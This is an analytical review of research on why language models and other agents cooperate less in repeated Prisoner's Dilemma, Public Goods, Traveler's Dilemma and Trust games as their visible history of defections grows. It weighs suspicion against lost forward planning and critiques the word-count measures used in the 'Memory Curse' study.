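# Suspicion or loss of planning: why agents with a long record of defections stop cooperating

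## Why an agent might stop cooperating in a repeated game

In a social dilemma, each participant gains by acting selfishly, but everyone would do better if all of them cooperated. In a repeated game, the same players face the same choice many times and can react to what happened before. Repetition normally helps cooperation, because a player who acts selfishly, or "defects", can expect to suffer for it in later rounds. But agents (people, or computer programs that choose their own moves) often cooperate less as their record of past defections grows, and they may go on defecting long after a return to cooperation would have benefited both sides. Researchers disagree about why. The agents may have become suspicious of their partners, or they may have stopped thinking about future benefits. The dispute took this form when Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) argued in *The Memory Curse* that language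 models, the AI systems behind chatbots, cooperate less because they stop planning ahead rather than because they grow suspicious.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma, once and many times

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The table shows one player's points, with the values Liu and colleagues used.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
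| Player cooperates | 200 | 0 |
| Player defects | 300 | 100 |

Defecting is better whatever the partner does, because it earns 300 instead of 200 against a cooperator and 100 instead of 0 against a defector. So two players who each follow their own interest end up with 100 apiece when they could have had 200. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only outcome from which neither player can gain by changing their choice alone. The same is true for any payoffs where defecting alone beats mutual cooperation, which beats mutual defection, which beats cooperating alone.

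In 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play a game of this kind 100 times in a row. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) reports that the two did not defect in every round, and that John Nash, commenting on a draft of their report, distinguished games of fixed length from games with no set end. If both players know that round 100 is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, since nothing comes after. Then nothing they do in round 99 can influence round 100, so they have no reason to cooperate in round 99 either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Experimenters who want to leave room for cooperation therefore set a continuation probability, the chance after each round that another follows. If that chance is 99%, a player can expect 99 more rounds on average and never knows that the current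 one is the last.

A partner playing grim trigger cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever. If the game continues after each round with probability p, cooperating throughout earns an expected 200/(1 − p) points against this partner, while defecting from now on earns 300 + 100p/(1 − p). Cooperation does at least as well when p is at least one half. The folk theorem generalises this result. When players give enough weight to later rounds, losing future cooperation can outweigh the gain from defecting today, and there is an equilibrium for every share of mutual cooperation, from none to all. Swistak (2025), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, uses the plural "folk theorems" because different versions of the game have the same abundance of equilibria.

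Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, so cooperation in a repeated game is possible but not guaranteed. A pair that has fallen into defection can stay there without either player making a mistake.

How much the past matters depends on the strategy. Tit for tat, which won both of the political scientist Robert Axelrod's well-known computer tournaments of the early 1980s, cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move, so a longer record makes no difference to a player who follows it. A player who follows grim trigger stops cooperating if the record contains a single defection, and the more rounds that player can see, the more likely it is to contain one. Tit for tat is more forgiving, but after a partner defects, it cooperates again only once the partner has cooperated. Two tit-for-tat players who have both just defected will therefore keep defecting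 unless one of them breaks from the strategy and cooperates first, accepting a lower payoff in that round without knowing whether the partner will respond.

### Four explanations for the same silence

From here on, suspicion means a low expectation that the partner will cooperate or will reciprocate cooperation. The two expectations can differ. An agent may be certain that the partner will defect in the next round and still think that one cooperative move would get the partner to start cooperating.

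Paranoia is suspicion greater than the record warrants. Without the comparison to the record, the word would just mean expecting the worst. Liu and colleagues use the word more loosely, for defensive vocabulary such as "risk" and "betray" in the text a model writes before it chooses.

Forward-looking intent means choosing an action now for its effect on later rounds. It doesn't require kindness, and an agent that cares only about its own points will often cooperate because of it. An agent may lose this intent gradually, by giving later rounds less and less weight, or it may fail to consider them at all. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) gives each possibility its own parameter in a mathematical model of choice. A discount factor between 0 and 1 sets the weight of future consequences, and a separate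 parameter sets the probability that the agent plans only one step ahead on any given decision. An agent with a discount factor of zero chooses as if it always planned only one step ahead.

A test that distinguishes suspicion from lost planning also has to rule out accurate pessimism, in which the agent expects defection because the record justifies it. If the partner has ignored every friendly move so far, giving up may be the best choice available, and in that case nothing is wrong with the agent's beliefs or planning.

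An agent might also stop cooperating because it copies the most common actions in the visible record, without considering its partner or the future. Language models learn by continuing text, and after eighty rounds of defection the obvious continuation is another defection. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) measured something close to this in a task with no partner, where models chose among ten buttons with uncertain rewards. The researchers filled the visible history with random choices, then repeated the last one up to a hundred times. The smallest version of Google's Gemma2, with 2 billion parameters, chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, even when its reward was low, and its confidence in that choice rose with each repetition. The 27-billion-parameter version chose the most frequent button 14% of the time.

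The larger model had a different weakness. It kept choosing whichever button had given the best reward so far and left many of the others untried. In a dilemma, that habit could also produce defection, at least where the visible record shows cooperative moves earning 0 and defections earning 100. The models chose between buttons, not how to treat a partner, and they are small by 2026 standards, so the 96% doesn't estimate how often copying drives defection in a social game. It does show that a model can repeat a bad action just because that action fills the record it sees.

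### The price of a peace offer

Two players stuck in mutual defection each earn 100 points a round. If one of them cooperates for a single round, that player earns 0 instead of 100 when the partner defects again, or 200 instead of 300 when the partner also cooperates. Either way, the player earns 100 points less that round than by defecting.

Let q be the probability that the move restores cooperation, and let H be the number of later rounds that the agent takes into account. Restored cooperation brings 200 a round instead of 100, a gain of 100 in each of those H rounds. The expected gain is therefore 100 × q × H, against a certain cost of 100, and the move pays when

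q × H > 1, or in other words q > 1/H.

An agent that looks 50 rounds ahead should make the offer if it sees more than a 2% chance of success. An agent that looks 2 rounds ahead needs more than 50%. (The sum assumes that the players keep cooperating once they have started again, and that a failed offer costs nothing beyond the one round. A partner who wants to see three friendly moves in a row before answering would roughly triple the price.)

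An agent that looks 50 rounds ahead (H = 50) but gives the offer only a 1% chance (q = 0.01) expects to gain 50 points from cooperating. An agent that looks only 2 rounds ahead but gives the offer a 30% chance expects to gain 60. Cooperating means giving up 100 points in both cases, so both agents defect. An observer who sees only the defection can infer that q × H is at most 1, but can't tell whether q has fallen, which is suspicion, or H has fallen, which is loss of planning.

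Abels and colleagues describe how an action in a strategic setting depends on beliefs about others and planning depth as well as on preferences. An agent may cooperate out of concern for its partner or merely because it is wrong about who the partner is, and what looks like selfishness may be limited planning. They therefore estimate preferences together with decision habits, including a tendency to repeat earlier actions, and they report that this predicts unseen choices better than a model that assumes optimal planning. This approach helps with H but less obviously with q, because the model values each action under an assumed policy for the partner. If that assumed partner is friendlier than the one the agent expects, the fitted model will make a suspicious agent look impatient.

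The same calculation shows how much evidence would justify an agent's pessimism. Fifty rounds of mutual defection are good evidence that the partner will defect in round 51, but no evidence about how it would respond to a cooperative move, because neither player has made one. Suppose an agent starts by treating every value of q, the chance that a cooperative offer succeeds, as equally likely. After n failed offers, its estimate of q should be 1/(n + 2), a standard result in probability. An agent that looks 50 rounds ahead would then need 49 failed offers before giving up became the better choice. That figure depends heavily on the starting assumption, and an agent with good reason to think its partner stubborn could stop much sooner. Still, a long record of defections with few attempts to restore cooperation does not by itself justify giving up. The number of failed offers is therefore a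 better guide than the number of defections to whether an agent is accurately pessimistic or paranoid.

### Experiments that could separate them

Defection alone doesn't show which explanation is right, so an experimenter has to change something else and watch what happens. The table lists what each explanation implies for five such changes. These predictions are reasoned from the definitions above, not taken from experiments. For suspicion, they use the "paranoia" case, and they assume the agent is already defecting after a long record of defections.

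| The experimenter ... | Paranoia | Accurate pessimism | Loss of planning | Pattern copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| asks what the partner will do | Forecast is worse than the partner's real behaviour | Forecast is low and correct | Forecast can be correct, even hopeful; the agent defects anyway | Forecast, if the agent gives one, repeats the record |
| brings in a new partner | Cooperation returns if the distrust was personal | Cooperation returns | Defection continues | Defection continues while the old record is visible |
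| guarantees that the partner reciprocates | Cooperation returns | Cooperation returns | Defection continues if the horizon is very short | Defection continues |
| changes the continuation probability | Cooperation moves with it, unless q is tiny | The same | Little or no reaction | No reaction |
| offers a delayed reward, with no partner | Agent waits for the reward | Agent waits | Agent takes the quick points | No defections to copy, so no failure |

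To test for suspicion, the experimenter should ask the agent what its partner would do after a cooperative move, because the expected value of trying to repair cooperation depends on q, the probability that the partner would cooperate in response. Asking what the partner will do next doesn't separate paranoid agents from short-sighted ones, since almost any agent will answer "defect" after fifty rounds of mutual defection. The experimenter should then compare the agent's answer with what the partner actually does after a cooperative move, to distinguish paranoia from accurate pessimism. Even then, a stated belief may not drive the agent's choice. In the button tasks of Schmied and colleagues, the models reasoned correctly 87% of the time, but chose the greedy button in 64% of the cases with correct reasoning.

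Switching to a new partner separates the explanations only if the old record stays visible and is clearly marked as belonging to a different partner. If the experimenter erases the record too, a copying agent has nothing left to copy and will seem to have recovered. The larger problem is that suspicion can carry over to new partners. A person cheated fifty times by one partner may distrust the next on sight, which looks the same to an observer as no longer planning. This distrust is sometimes reasonable. If the new partner comes from the same population as the old one, or is another copy of the same program, the old record is evidence about the new partner, and continued defection may reflect accurate pessimism.

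The experimenter could guarantee reciprocity, making q equal to 1, by replacing the partner with a program that plays tit for tat and telling the agent so. Distrust should then stop mattering if the agent believes the announcement, though a thoroughly paranoid one may not. But at q = 1 the offer is worthwhile for any H above 1, so a moderately short-sighted agent, which looks only 2 rounds ahead and previously needed better than even odds, now cooperates too. A return to cooperation is therefore weak evidence for suspicion. Continued defection is more informative, because it suggests that the agent considers almost nothing beyond the current round, that it copies, or that it doesn't believe the experimenter.

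For an agent that takes the whole expected future into account, the continuation probability p sets H at p/(1 − p), so the threshold for q is (1 − p)/p. That is about 1% when p is 99%, about 11% when p is 90%, and 100% when p is 50%, the same point at which grim trigger stopped supporting cooperation. An agent that sees a 5% chance of repair should therefore make the offer when p is 99% and withhold it when p is 90%. If it does, it is still planning, however pessimistic it is. If its behavior doesn't change with p, the cause is less clear. It may have stopped planning, or its q may be below 1%, which is too low to justify an offer at any p between 50% and 99%. It may also have ignored p from the start, in which case it has lost nothing, so the experimenter has to vary p both before and after the bad record builds up and compare the two reactions.

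A task with delayed reward and no partner can use the same arithmetic. The agent may give up 100 points now for a 30% chance of 100 extra points in each of the next 50 rounds. Suspicion of the old partner has no bearing on this offer, so an agent that still plans should take it. A planning task given on another day would measure the agent's general ability to plan, not how the bad record affected it. Even an agent that takes the offer may stop planning when it faces someone who has let it down, and the task would miss that loss of forward-looking intent. Refusing the offer is also inconclusive, since an agent that has learned to distrust everybody may distrust the experimenter who promises the later points.

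All five changes rest on the assumption that there is a single cause, but lost trust and shorter planning may act together. Suppose an agent starts with q at 10% and looks 50 rounds ahead, so that q × H is 5 and a peace offer is well worth making. A bad record then cuts q to 4% and H to 20. Neither change alone would have stopped the agent cooperating, because 4% over 50 rounds and 10% over 20 rounds both give 2. Together they give 0.8, and the agent defects. Restoring either the agent's trust or its planning will bring cooperation back, so an experimenter who restores only one may wrongly conclude that its loss was the sole cause.

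## Cooperation collapse in seven language models with long records

Liu and colleagues tested whether a longer record makes language models less cooperative. They had copies of the same model play each other for hundreds of rounds and varied the history length (HL), which is the number of past rounds an agent can see when it chooses. They set HL to 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80.

All seven models have open weights, so anyone can download and run them. They are Google's Gemma-3-12B, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-4-Scout-17B, Mistral AI's Mistral-7B, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The number before each "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters, except that Llama-4-Scout's counts only the parameters active at any moment. Each model played four games, and each of the 28 combinations of model and game ran three times at every history length.

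Before each move, a player received the rules, the visible rounds with everyone's moves and points, and a statement that another round would follow with 99% probability. The player was also instructed to maximise its total payoff in the long run rather than its payoff in the current round. It then reasoned in up to 500 words and chose its move. A player that looked only at the current round was therefore disregarding an explicit instruction.

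The games seem to have run to their 500-round limit, and the 99% chance of another round seems to have been only something the players believed. The paper counts 378,000 reasoning traces, which is exactly 28 × 9 × 3 × 500, and it quotes one from round 500. If the 99% chance had really decided when games ended, fewer than one in a hundred would have reached round 500, and more than half would have ended before anyone could see 80 past rounds.

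### Three more dilemmas

The models played the Prisoner's Dilemma and three other games whose rules follow *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which compares ways to get language models to cooperate.

In the Public Goods Game, three players each start the round with 1 point and either keep it or put it in a common pool. The pool grows by half, and the three share it equally, whether they contributed or not. Each player therefore gets half a point back for every point contributed, so a contributor loses half a point and the other two gain half a point each. Each player ends up with 1.5 points if everyone contributes and 1 point if nobody does.

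In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each claim 2, 3, 4 or 5 points. If the claims match, each player gets that amount. If they differ, both get the lower claim, but the lower claimant also gains 2 points and the higher claimant loses 2. Only a claim of 5 counts as cooperation. A player who claims 4 against a partner's 5 gets 6 points, and one who claims 3 against a partner's 4 gets 5. Two players who keep undercutting each other end up with 2 points each, although they could have had 5.

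In the Trust Game, one player, the investor, decides whether to invest. At the same time, the other player, the trustee, decides whether to share the returns. The table shows the investor's points first.

| | Trustee shares | Trustee keeps the returns |
|---|---|---|
| Investor invests | 10, 10 | 0, 20 |
| Investor doesn't invest | 6, 2 | 4, 4 |

The trustee always earns more in the current round by keeping the returns, so only later rounds can give it a reason to share. Investing pays 10 instead of 6 if the trustee shares and 0 instead of 4 if it doesn't, so even an investor that considers only the current round should invest when it thinks the trustee is more likely than not to share. Suspicion alone can therefore stop an investor from cooperating, while a trustee can stop because it no longer considers the future, whatever it believes about its partner. A cooperation rate that pools the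 two roles doesn't separate these causes.

### From two visible rounds to eighty

Most models rarely cooperated when they could see no past rounds, as one would expect from players who can neither reward nor punish. Llama-3.3-70B, for instance, contributed 2.9% of the time in the Public Goods Game. There were exceptions, such as Mistral-7B, which cooperated 82% of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A record of one or two rounds usually raised cooperation sharply, but with longer records it often fell again.

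The next table gives the average cooperation rate, in percent, at HL=2 and then at HL=80. Asterisks mark the ten combinations that Liu and colleagues call "memory immune" because cooperation supposedly stayed at or above 95% at every history length. They call the other 18 "memory cursed".

| Model | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public Goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 100 → 100* | 74.0 → 53.0 | 70.3 → 35.3 | 51.2 → 9.5 |
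| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.1 → 20.6 | 43.5 → 5.2 | 42.0 → 2.7 | 28.7 → 3.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100 → 100* | 75.4 → 4.0 | 92.8 → 12.6 | 92.7 → 7.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 → 100* | 99.8 → 100* | 100 → 100* | 50.8 → 6.9 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 100 → 100* | 82.6 → 45.8 | 99.2 → 100* | 45.0 → 2.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 96.9 → 85.3 | 74.9 → 50.3 | 25.2 → 16.6 | 37.8 → 34.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 100 → 100* | 99.2 → 97.9* | 88.9 → 8.0 | 98.0 → 98.3* |

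Some of these drops are very large. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B went from cooperating nine times out of ten to two times out of ten. The larger GPT-OSS-120B cooperated in every round of that game at both history lengths, but its cooperation collapsed in the other three games, so neither a model's size nor its cooperation in one game guarantees that it will cooperate in another. Cooperation also dropped in the Trust Game for Llama-3.3-70B, the most reliable cooperator of the seven.

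### Gemma in the Trust Game

Liu and colleagues quote the reasoning of Gemma-3-12B in the Trust Game at three history lengths. With no record, in round 1, it notes that defecting earns 20 points if the partner cooperates and 4 otherwise, while cooperating "guarantees a modest payoff (10 points)", and it defects. (The 10 points aren't guaranteed. They depend on the partner cooperating too.)

At HL=2, in round 3, the partner has just defected and probably expects Gemma to defect too. Gemma switches to cooperation as a peace offer to break the pattern. It accepts that the partner may defect again, but reasons that its long-term average could improve if the partner "starts cooperating more".

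By round 256 at HL=80, Gemma's partner is still defecting, and Gemma chooses to keep mirroring it for a steady 4 points a round. Its stated reason is that "no change in strategy is warranted given the opponent's unwavering behavior."

This reasoning could come from a model that has stopped planning. It doesn't compare the 4 points with the 10 that mutual cooperation would earn, or cover how the partner would respond to a friendly move. An investor would lose at most 4 points by making such a move and a trustee at most 2, while success would bring 6 extra points in every later round. With 99 more rounds expected, the move is worth making if it has even a 0.7% chance of working. But an agent that had ruled out any cooperation from its partner, rightly or wrongly, could produce the same sentences. These are also single examples that the researchers picked to illustrate a pattern.

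Gemma's average payoffs suggest that some of the pessimism was accurate. Under the payoffs above, the two players average 10 points in any round in which the investor invests and 4 in any other, whatever the trustee does, so the average payoff reveals how often investors invested. At HL=2 it was 8.59, which implies that they invested in about 77% of rounds. For the pooled cooperation rate to come out at 51.2%, trustees must have shared in only about 26%. At HL=80 the same sum gives roughly 20% for investors and close to zero for trustees. (These are rough figures. They assume that the reported averages cover both players, and a few of the paper's averages in this game come out slightly above 10, which the printed payoffs don't allow.)

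If that is right, Gemma's investors at HL=2 were mostly handing money to trustees who kept it. An investor who can see 80 rounds has much better evidence of this, so a lower investment rate is partly a sensible reaction. The trustees' failure is different, since they were already keeping most of the returns when they could see only two rounds.

### Cursed, immune and in between

The two labels simplify the data. Nine of the ten "immune" combinations fall below 95% at HL=0, which is understandable because reciprocity needs a record. But Llama-4-Scout counts as immune in the Traveler's Dilemma even though it cooperates only 0.4% of the time at HL=1. Even from HL=2 upward, the range the label is meant to describe, Qwen2.5-Coder's cooperation in the Trust Game falls to 94.1%, 92.0% and 90.2% at history lengths of 3, 5 and 10 before it recovers to 99%.

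"Cursed" covers the remaining 18 combinations, including Mistral-7B in the Trust Game, where cooperation falls 3 points between HL=2 and HL=80 and is slightly higher at HL=5 than at HL=2. The paper describes the decline in these combinations as severe and monotonic, meaning that cooperation never rises as the record grows. GPT-OSS-120B's decline in the Traveler's Dilemma is severe but not monotonic, since cooperation rises from 78% at HL=5 to 100% at HL=10 before falling to 13% at HL=80.

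Still, the basic result doesn't depend on the labels. Cooperation is lower at HL=80 than at HL=2 in all 18 cursed combinations, and in 15 of them the drop is at least 20 percentage points. The three smaller drops are all in Mistral-7B.

In the Traveler's Dilemma, the size of a drop can mislead for another reason, because the cooperation rate doesn't distinguish claims just below full cooperation from much lower ones. Qwen2.5-Coder's cooperation rate fell from 88.9% to 8.0%, but its average payoff at HL=80 was 3.97 points, almost exactly what two players earn if both claim 4. Qwen seems to have settled one step below full cooperation, and its earnings fell by about 18%. GPT-OSS-20B had a similar cooperation rate, 2.7%, but averaged 2.17 points, close to the worst outcome.

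Three runs per setting are also few when the runs differ this much. At HL=40, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 34% in the Traveler's Dilemma with a standard deviation of 47 points, which is what three runs produce when the model cooperates almost throughout one and almost never in the other two. Gemma's 63% in the same game, with a standard deviation of 42, looks like the reverse, with high cooperation in two runs and low cooperation in one. In such cases, the average doesn't match any of the runs, and a fourth run could change it a lot. Other results are much steadier. GPT-OSS-120B's fall from 75% to 4% in the Public Goods Game has standard deviations of under 3 points, as do most of the Trust Game results at HL=80.

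### Partners made from the same model

The pattern of good and bad runs points to a deeper problem with the design. Liu and colleagues used self-play, in which copies of one model play each other and produce the record they later read. GPT-OSS-120B cooperated in every round of the Prisoner's Dilemma from HL=1 upward, so at HL=80 its players saw a record of 80 cooperative rounds. This result doesn't show that the model is immune to a long history of defections, because its players never had one.

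This applies to five of the seven models in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and very nearly to Llama-3.3-70B in the Public Goods Game and the Traveler's Dilemma. These combinations show models cooperating from the start and continuing to do so. Qwen2.5-Coder in the Public Goods Game is more informative. Its players defected about 2% of the time, and in one quoted trace from HL=80 the model mentions rounds in which one or two players deviated, then contributes anyway. This is a kind of forgiveness, although the record was overwhelmingly cooperative.

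Self-play also makes the collapses harder to interpret, because a change in history length affects both players at once and each player's moves become part of what the other sees. Liu and colleagues suggest that a stray defection provokes retaliation, which stays in view as long as the window allows. At HL=2 it disappears after two rounds, and the pair starts afresh whether or not either player has forgiven the other. At HL=80 it remains for 80 rounds, during which new retaliation can accumulate. A small difference in how readily each copy forgives could therefore grow into a large difference in cooperation. The researchers also cite pattern copying as a cause, which fits poorly with their main explanation, the loss of forward-looking intent.

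A cleaner test would give every model the same partner, with defections at fixed points. Liu and colleagues partly do this in later experiments that replace the real record or pair players with unequal memories. Akata, Schulz and colleagues had already run a small version of the test on older models in *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025). The partner was a simple program that defected in the first round of a Prisoner's Dilemma and cooperated in the remaining nine. OpenAI's GPT-4 never cooperated with it again after that one defection, and it did the same when the wording, labels and length of the game were changed.

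To test whether GPT-4 was suspicious, Akata and colleagues told it that the other player would defect once and cooperate otherwise. GPT-4 then defected in all ten rounds, including the first. Distrust can't explain this, because GPT-4 had been told to expect cooperation and used that information to earn more. The defections don't show a failure to plan either, because defecting every round is the best possible play against a program that never retaliates in a game with a known last round. When the researchers instead told GPT-4 that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, it began cooperating again, so its apparent grudge depended heavily on how it understood the situation.

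### Other models before and since

A longer record hasn't always reduced cooperation. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) reports 100-round Prisoner's Dilemmas in which Meta's Llama 2 switched to steady defection within about ten rounds. It kept defecting until the end when it could see only the last 10 rounds, but when it could see the whole game, it gradually returned to cooperation and cooperated fully after round 50. The number of visible rounds made no difference to how Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 behaved. These models are old, but the results make it harder to treat the memory curse as a general property of language models.

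*Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a replication so far, though it comes from largely the same research group. It tested seven families of small open-weight models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, at three stages of training. The base model has only learned to continue text. The second stage adds training on example answers, and the third adds training on preferences or rewards. Copies of each model played seven social dilemmas for 200 rounds, with either 2 or 40 past rounds in view.

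In the six games with a simple choice between cooperating and not, the longer record lowered cooperation by an average of about 8 percentage points at the second stage and about 11 at the third. Cooperation fell in every family at both stages. The effect therefore appears in new models and new games, but it is smaller than in the original experiment, where cooperation fell by about 24 points between the same two history lengths, averaged over all 28 combinations.

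The base models' cooperation fell by only about 1 point, and in five of the seven families they cooperated slightly more with the longer record. The simplest version of pattern copying does not easily explain this, since one would expect a model trained only to continue text to copy the most. But the base models may not really have been playing the game. In a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which players give up some of their own payoff to help others, they cooperated about 54% of the time whether the help was worth 2.4 times what the helper gave up or only 1.1 times. If they barely react to the payoffs, they have no plan that a long record could disrupt. *Coopshift* also relies on self-play for its main results, so it shares the problem that the players produce the records themselves.

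Neither study includes a frontier model, one of the most capable systems available at the time. *CoopEval*, by Tewolde and colleagues, comes closer. It tested six newer models, including two from Google's Gemini 3 series, and paired them with one another and with copies of themselves. All six always defected when they played a dilemma only once. Given repetition or another mechanism that rewards cooperation, they mostly justified their choices by self-interest and strategic reasoning, and many recognised that cooperating could serve their own interests. This suggests newer models can reason about future benefits when a game calls for it. But *CoopEval* mainly compares mechanisms such as repetition, reputation and contracts, so it doesn't show whether that reasoning would last through eighty rounds of defection.

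## What the agents' written reasoning says about suspicion and the future

To explain why cooperation falls, Liu and colleagues examined the reasoning traces, the text each model wrote before choosing a move. Two word counts across about 378,000 of these traces are their direct evidence that models lose forward-looking intent rather than become paranoid.

### Four lists of words

One count compares defensive words with cooperative words. The other compares forward-looking words with history-following words. The table gives a sample from each list.

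| List | Sample entries |
|---|---|
| Defensive ("paranoia") | risk, betray, defect, deviate, punish, retaliate, exploit, suspicious, distrust, worst-case, selfish |
| Cooperative | cooperate, trust, trustworthy, mutual, together, joint, fair, long-term, forgive, optimal, beneficial |
| Forward-looking | future, long-term, signal, reputation, encourage, forgive, mutual benefit, both receive, win-win |
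| History-following | pattern, consistently, risk, exploit, betray, punish, retaliate, cannot trust, likely to defect, safer choice |

Each pair of lists produces a ratio between 0 and 1:

paranoia ratio = defensive words / (defensive words + cooperative words)

forward-looking ratio = forward-looking words / (forward-looking words + history-following words)

A paranoia ratio of 0.25, for example, means one defensive word for every three cooperative ones.

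Liu and colleagues also report how often words from the defensive and cooperative lists appear per 1,000 words of reasoning. The next table compares these rates for the same models when they could see 2 past rounds (HL=2) and when they could see 80. It pools all four games and covers five of the seven models, with GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B missing.

| Model | Defensive words per 1,000 | HL=80 level relative to HL=2 | Cooperative words per 1,000 | HL=80 level relative to HL=2 |
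|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 11.21 → 10.71 | 0.96 | 41.95 → 37.94 | 0.90 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 11.49 → 12.30 | 1.07 | 30.41 → 28.28 | 0.93 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 17.50 → 16.93 | 0.97 | 23.84 → 19.12 | 0.80 |
| Mistral-7B | 9.91 → 9.43 | 0.95 | 16.77 → 10.71 | 0.64 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 14.42 → 12.88 | 0.89 | 35.56 → 15.33 | 0.43 |

The agents' use of defensive words hardly changed, ending at 0.89 to 1.07 times its earlier level. Their use of cooperative words fell in every model, to between 0.43 and 0.93 times its earlier level.

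The forward-looking ratio also fell as the record grew. At HL=80 it averaged 0.504 in the "memory immune" combinations of model and game, where cooperation stayed high, and 0.340 in the "memory cursed" ones, where cooperation declined. That is about one forward-looking word for each history-following word in the immune combinations, and about one for every two in the cursed ones.

### The case for lost intent

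As the defections piled up, all five models wrote less about cooperation, and four of the five also wrote slightly less about risk, betrayal and exploitation. If suspicion had caused the collapse, one would expect them to write more about those dangers. GPT-OSS-20B's language of cooperation fell by 57%, a drop that chance is unlikely to explain given about 6,000 traces for each model at each history length.

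The forward-looking ratio supports the same conclusion. Where cooperation survived with eighty rounds of history visible, models still wrote about the future and shared benefits. The same model can keep cooperating with a long history in one game and stop in another, so a hopeful writing style alone doesn't explain why cooperation survives.

Liu and colleagues conclude that a long record makes a model less able to envision mutual benefit. On this account, a model that sees eighty rounds stops considering what a cooperative move might lead to, but it doesn't think worse of its partner than a model that sees two.

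### A paranoia ratio that rises without more defensive words

The paranoia ratio rose in all five models, which sounds like evidence for suspicion. GPT-OSS-20B shows why it isn't. From the word rates in the table, its ratio at HL=2 is

14.42 / (14.42 + 35.56) = 0.289

and at HL=80 it is

12.88 / (12.88 + 15.33) = 0.457.

The ratio rose by more than half entirely because the model used fewer cooperative words. It also used 11% fewer defensive words, so if its cooperative words had stayed at 35.56 per 1,000, the ratio would have fallen to 0.266. Liu and colleagues attribute the change mainly to reduced cooperative language, so this is more a problem with the ratio's name than with their argument.

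The ratios printed in the paper differ from these, however. It gives 0.293 and 0.487 for GPT-OSS-20B, and 0.524 and 0.611 for Mistral-7B, where the printed word rates imply 0.371 and 0.468. The paper doesn't explain the gap, which may come from averaging the ratios of separate traces or games instead of dividing the pooled rates. Both sets of ratios move in the same direction but by different amounts. Llama-3.3-70B's ratio, for example, rises by 0.03 in the paper and by less than 0.01 when calculated from the word rates.

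The drop in cooperative words also doesn't closely match the drop in cooperation. Mistral-7B used 36% fewer cooperative words at HL=80, but its cooperation rate fell by only about 12 percentage points on average across the four games. Llama-4-Scout used 7% fewer, and its cooperation fell by about 20 points. Scout was also the only model that used more defensive words, with an increase of 7%. It almost stopped cooperating in the Trust Game, though its average word use changed little.

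### What the cooperative and defensive lists measure

The list of cooperative words includes "trust", "trusting" and "trustworthy". An agent that has become suspicious will use these words less, and probably "mutual", "together" and "reciprocate" as well. Both explanations therefore predict a fall in cooperative words, so a fall doesn't show which one is correct.

The same list has some thirty entries, but only "long-term", in two spellings, and perhaps "sustain" refer to time. It doesn't include "future" or "long run", though "long run" appears in the prompt's instruction to players to maximise their total payoff. GPT-OSS-20B's use of cooperative words could therefore, in principle, have fallen by 57% even if it wrote about later rounds as often as before.

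The fall may also be a result of defection rather than its cause. A model that has decided to defect has less reason to write "cooperate" or "fair". In self-play, the record also contains fewer cooperative rounds to describe.

The defensive list has the opposite problem, because it mixes distrust with the ordinary vocabulary of the game. It counts "defect", "defection", "deviate" and "deviation", which any player might use to describe the options. It also counts "exploit" whether a model fears exploitation or plans to exploit someone else. The total could stay steady while "betray" and "distrust" became more common, if neutral terms became rarer at the same time. Counts for each word would show whether this happened, and Liu and colleagues could get them from their existing traces.

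A model's reasoning can also be thoroughly pessimistic without using any defensive words. The prompt labels the moves A0 and A1, so a partner's eighty defections can appear in the reasoning as eighty choices of "A1". In round 256, Gemma-3-12B refused to change course because of its partner's "unwavering behavior". The quoted passage contained no word from either the defensive or the cooperative list, so the paranoia count misses it. Yet the passage expresses a firm belief that the partner won't cooperate, which is the kind of suspicion that matters here, whether or not the record justified it.

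Another quoted passage comes from GPT-OSS-20B in the Public Goods Game, with 20 rounds in view. The model's stated plan is to keep defecting unless both of the others contribute "together, then reciprocate to raise joint payoff", and to avoid "being exploited". The passage has three cooperative words and one defensive word, so its paranoia ratio is 0.25. This is lower than the average for the same model's traces at HL=2, even though the plan is to refuse to cooperate first.

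Errors like these need not ruin an average over thousands of traces, provided that they are equally common at every history length. That is doubtful here, because a longer record changes what there is to describe. At HL=80, GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning in round 500 consists of one copied line from the record, with everyone's moves and points, followed by its own choice to defect. A trace like this adds to the total number of words and contributes nothing to any of the four lists. If recitation takes up more of the text as records grow, a constant rate of defensive words per 1,000 could mean more of them in the part that still contains reasoning. (A copied line followed by the same move also looks a lot like pattern copying, which neither ratio was built to detect.)

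### Suspicion inside the forward-looking ratio

The forward-looking ratio has a flawed denominator, although it should be the better test because its numerator includes "future", "signal" and "reputation". Only two of the sixteen history-following entries in the denominator, "pattern" and "consistently", describe the past. Nine of the others, including "betray", "suspicious" and "vulnerable", also appear on the defensive list, and the rest include "cannot trust" and "likely to defect".

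So suspicion alone can lower the ratio. Suppose a model writes ten forward-looking words and ten history-following words, for a ratio of 0.50. If it then grows more distrustful and writes twenty history-following words but still ten forward-looking ones, the ratio drops to 0.33, even though the model is thinking about the future as much as before. That drop is about the size of the gap between the immune and cursed settings.

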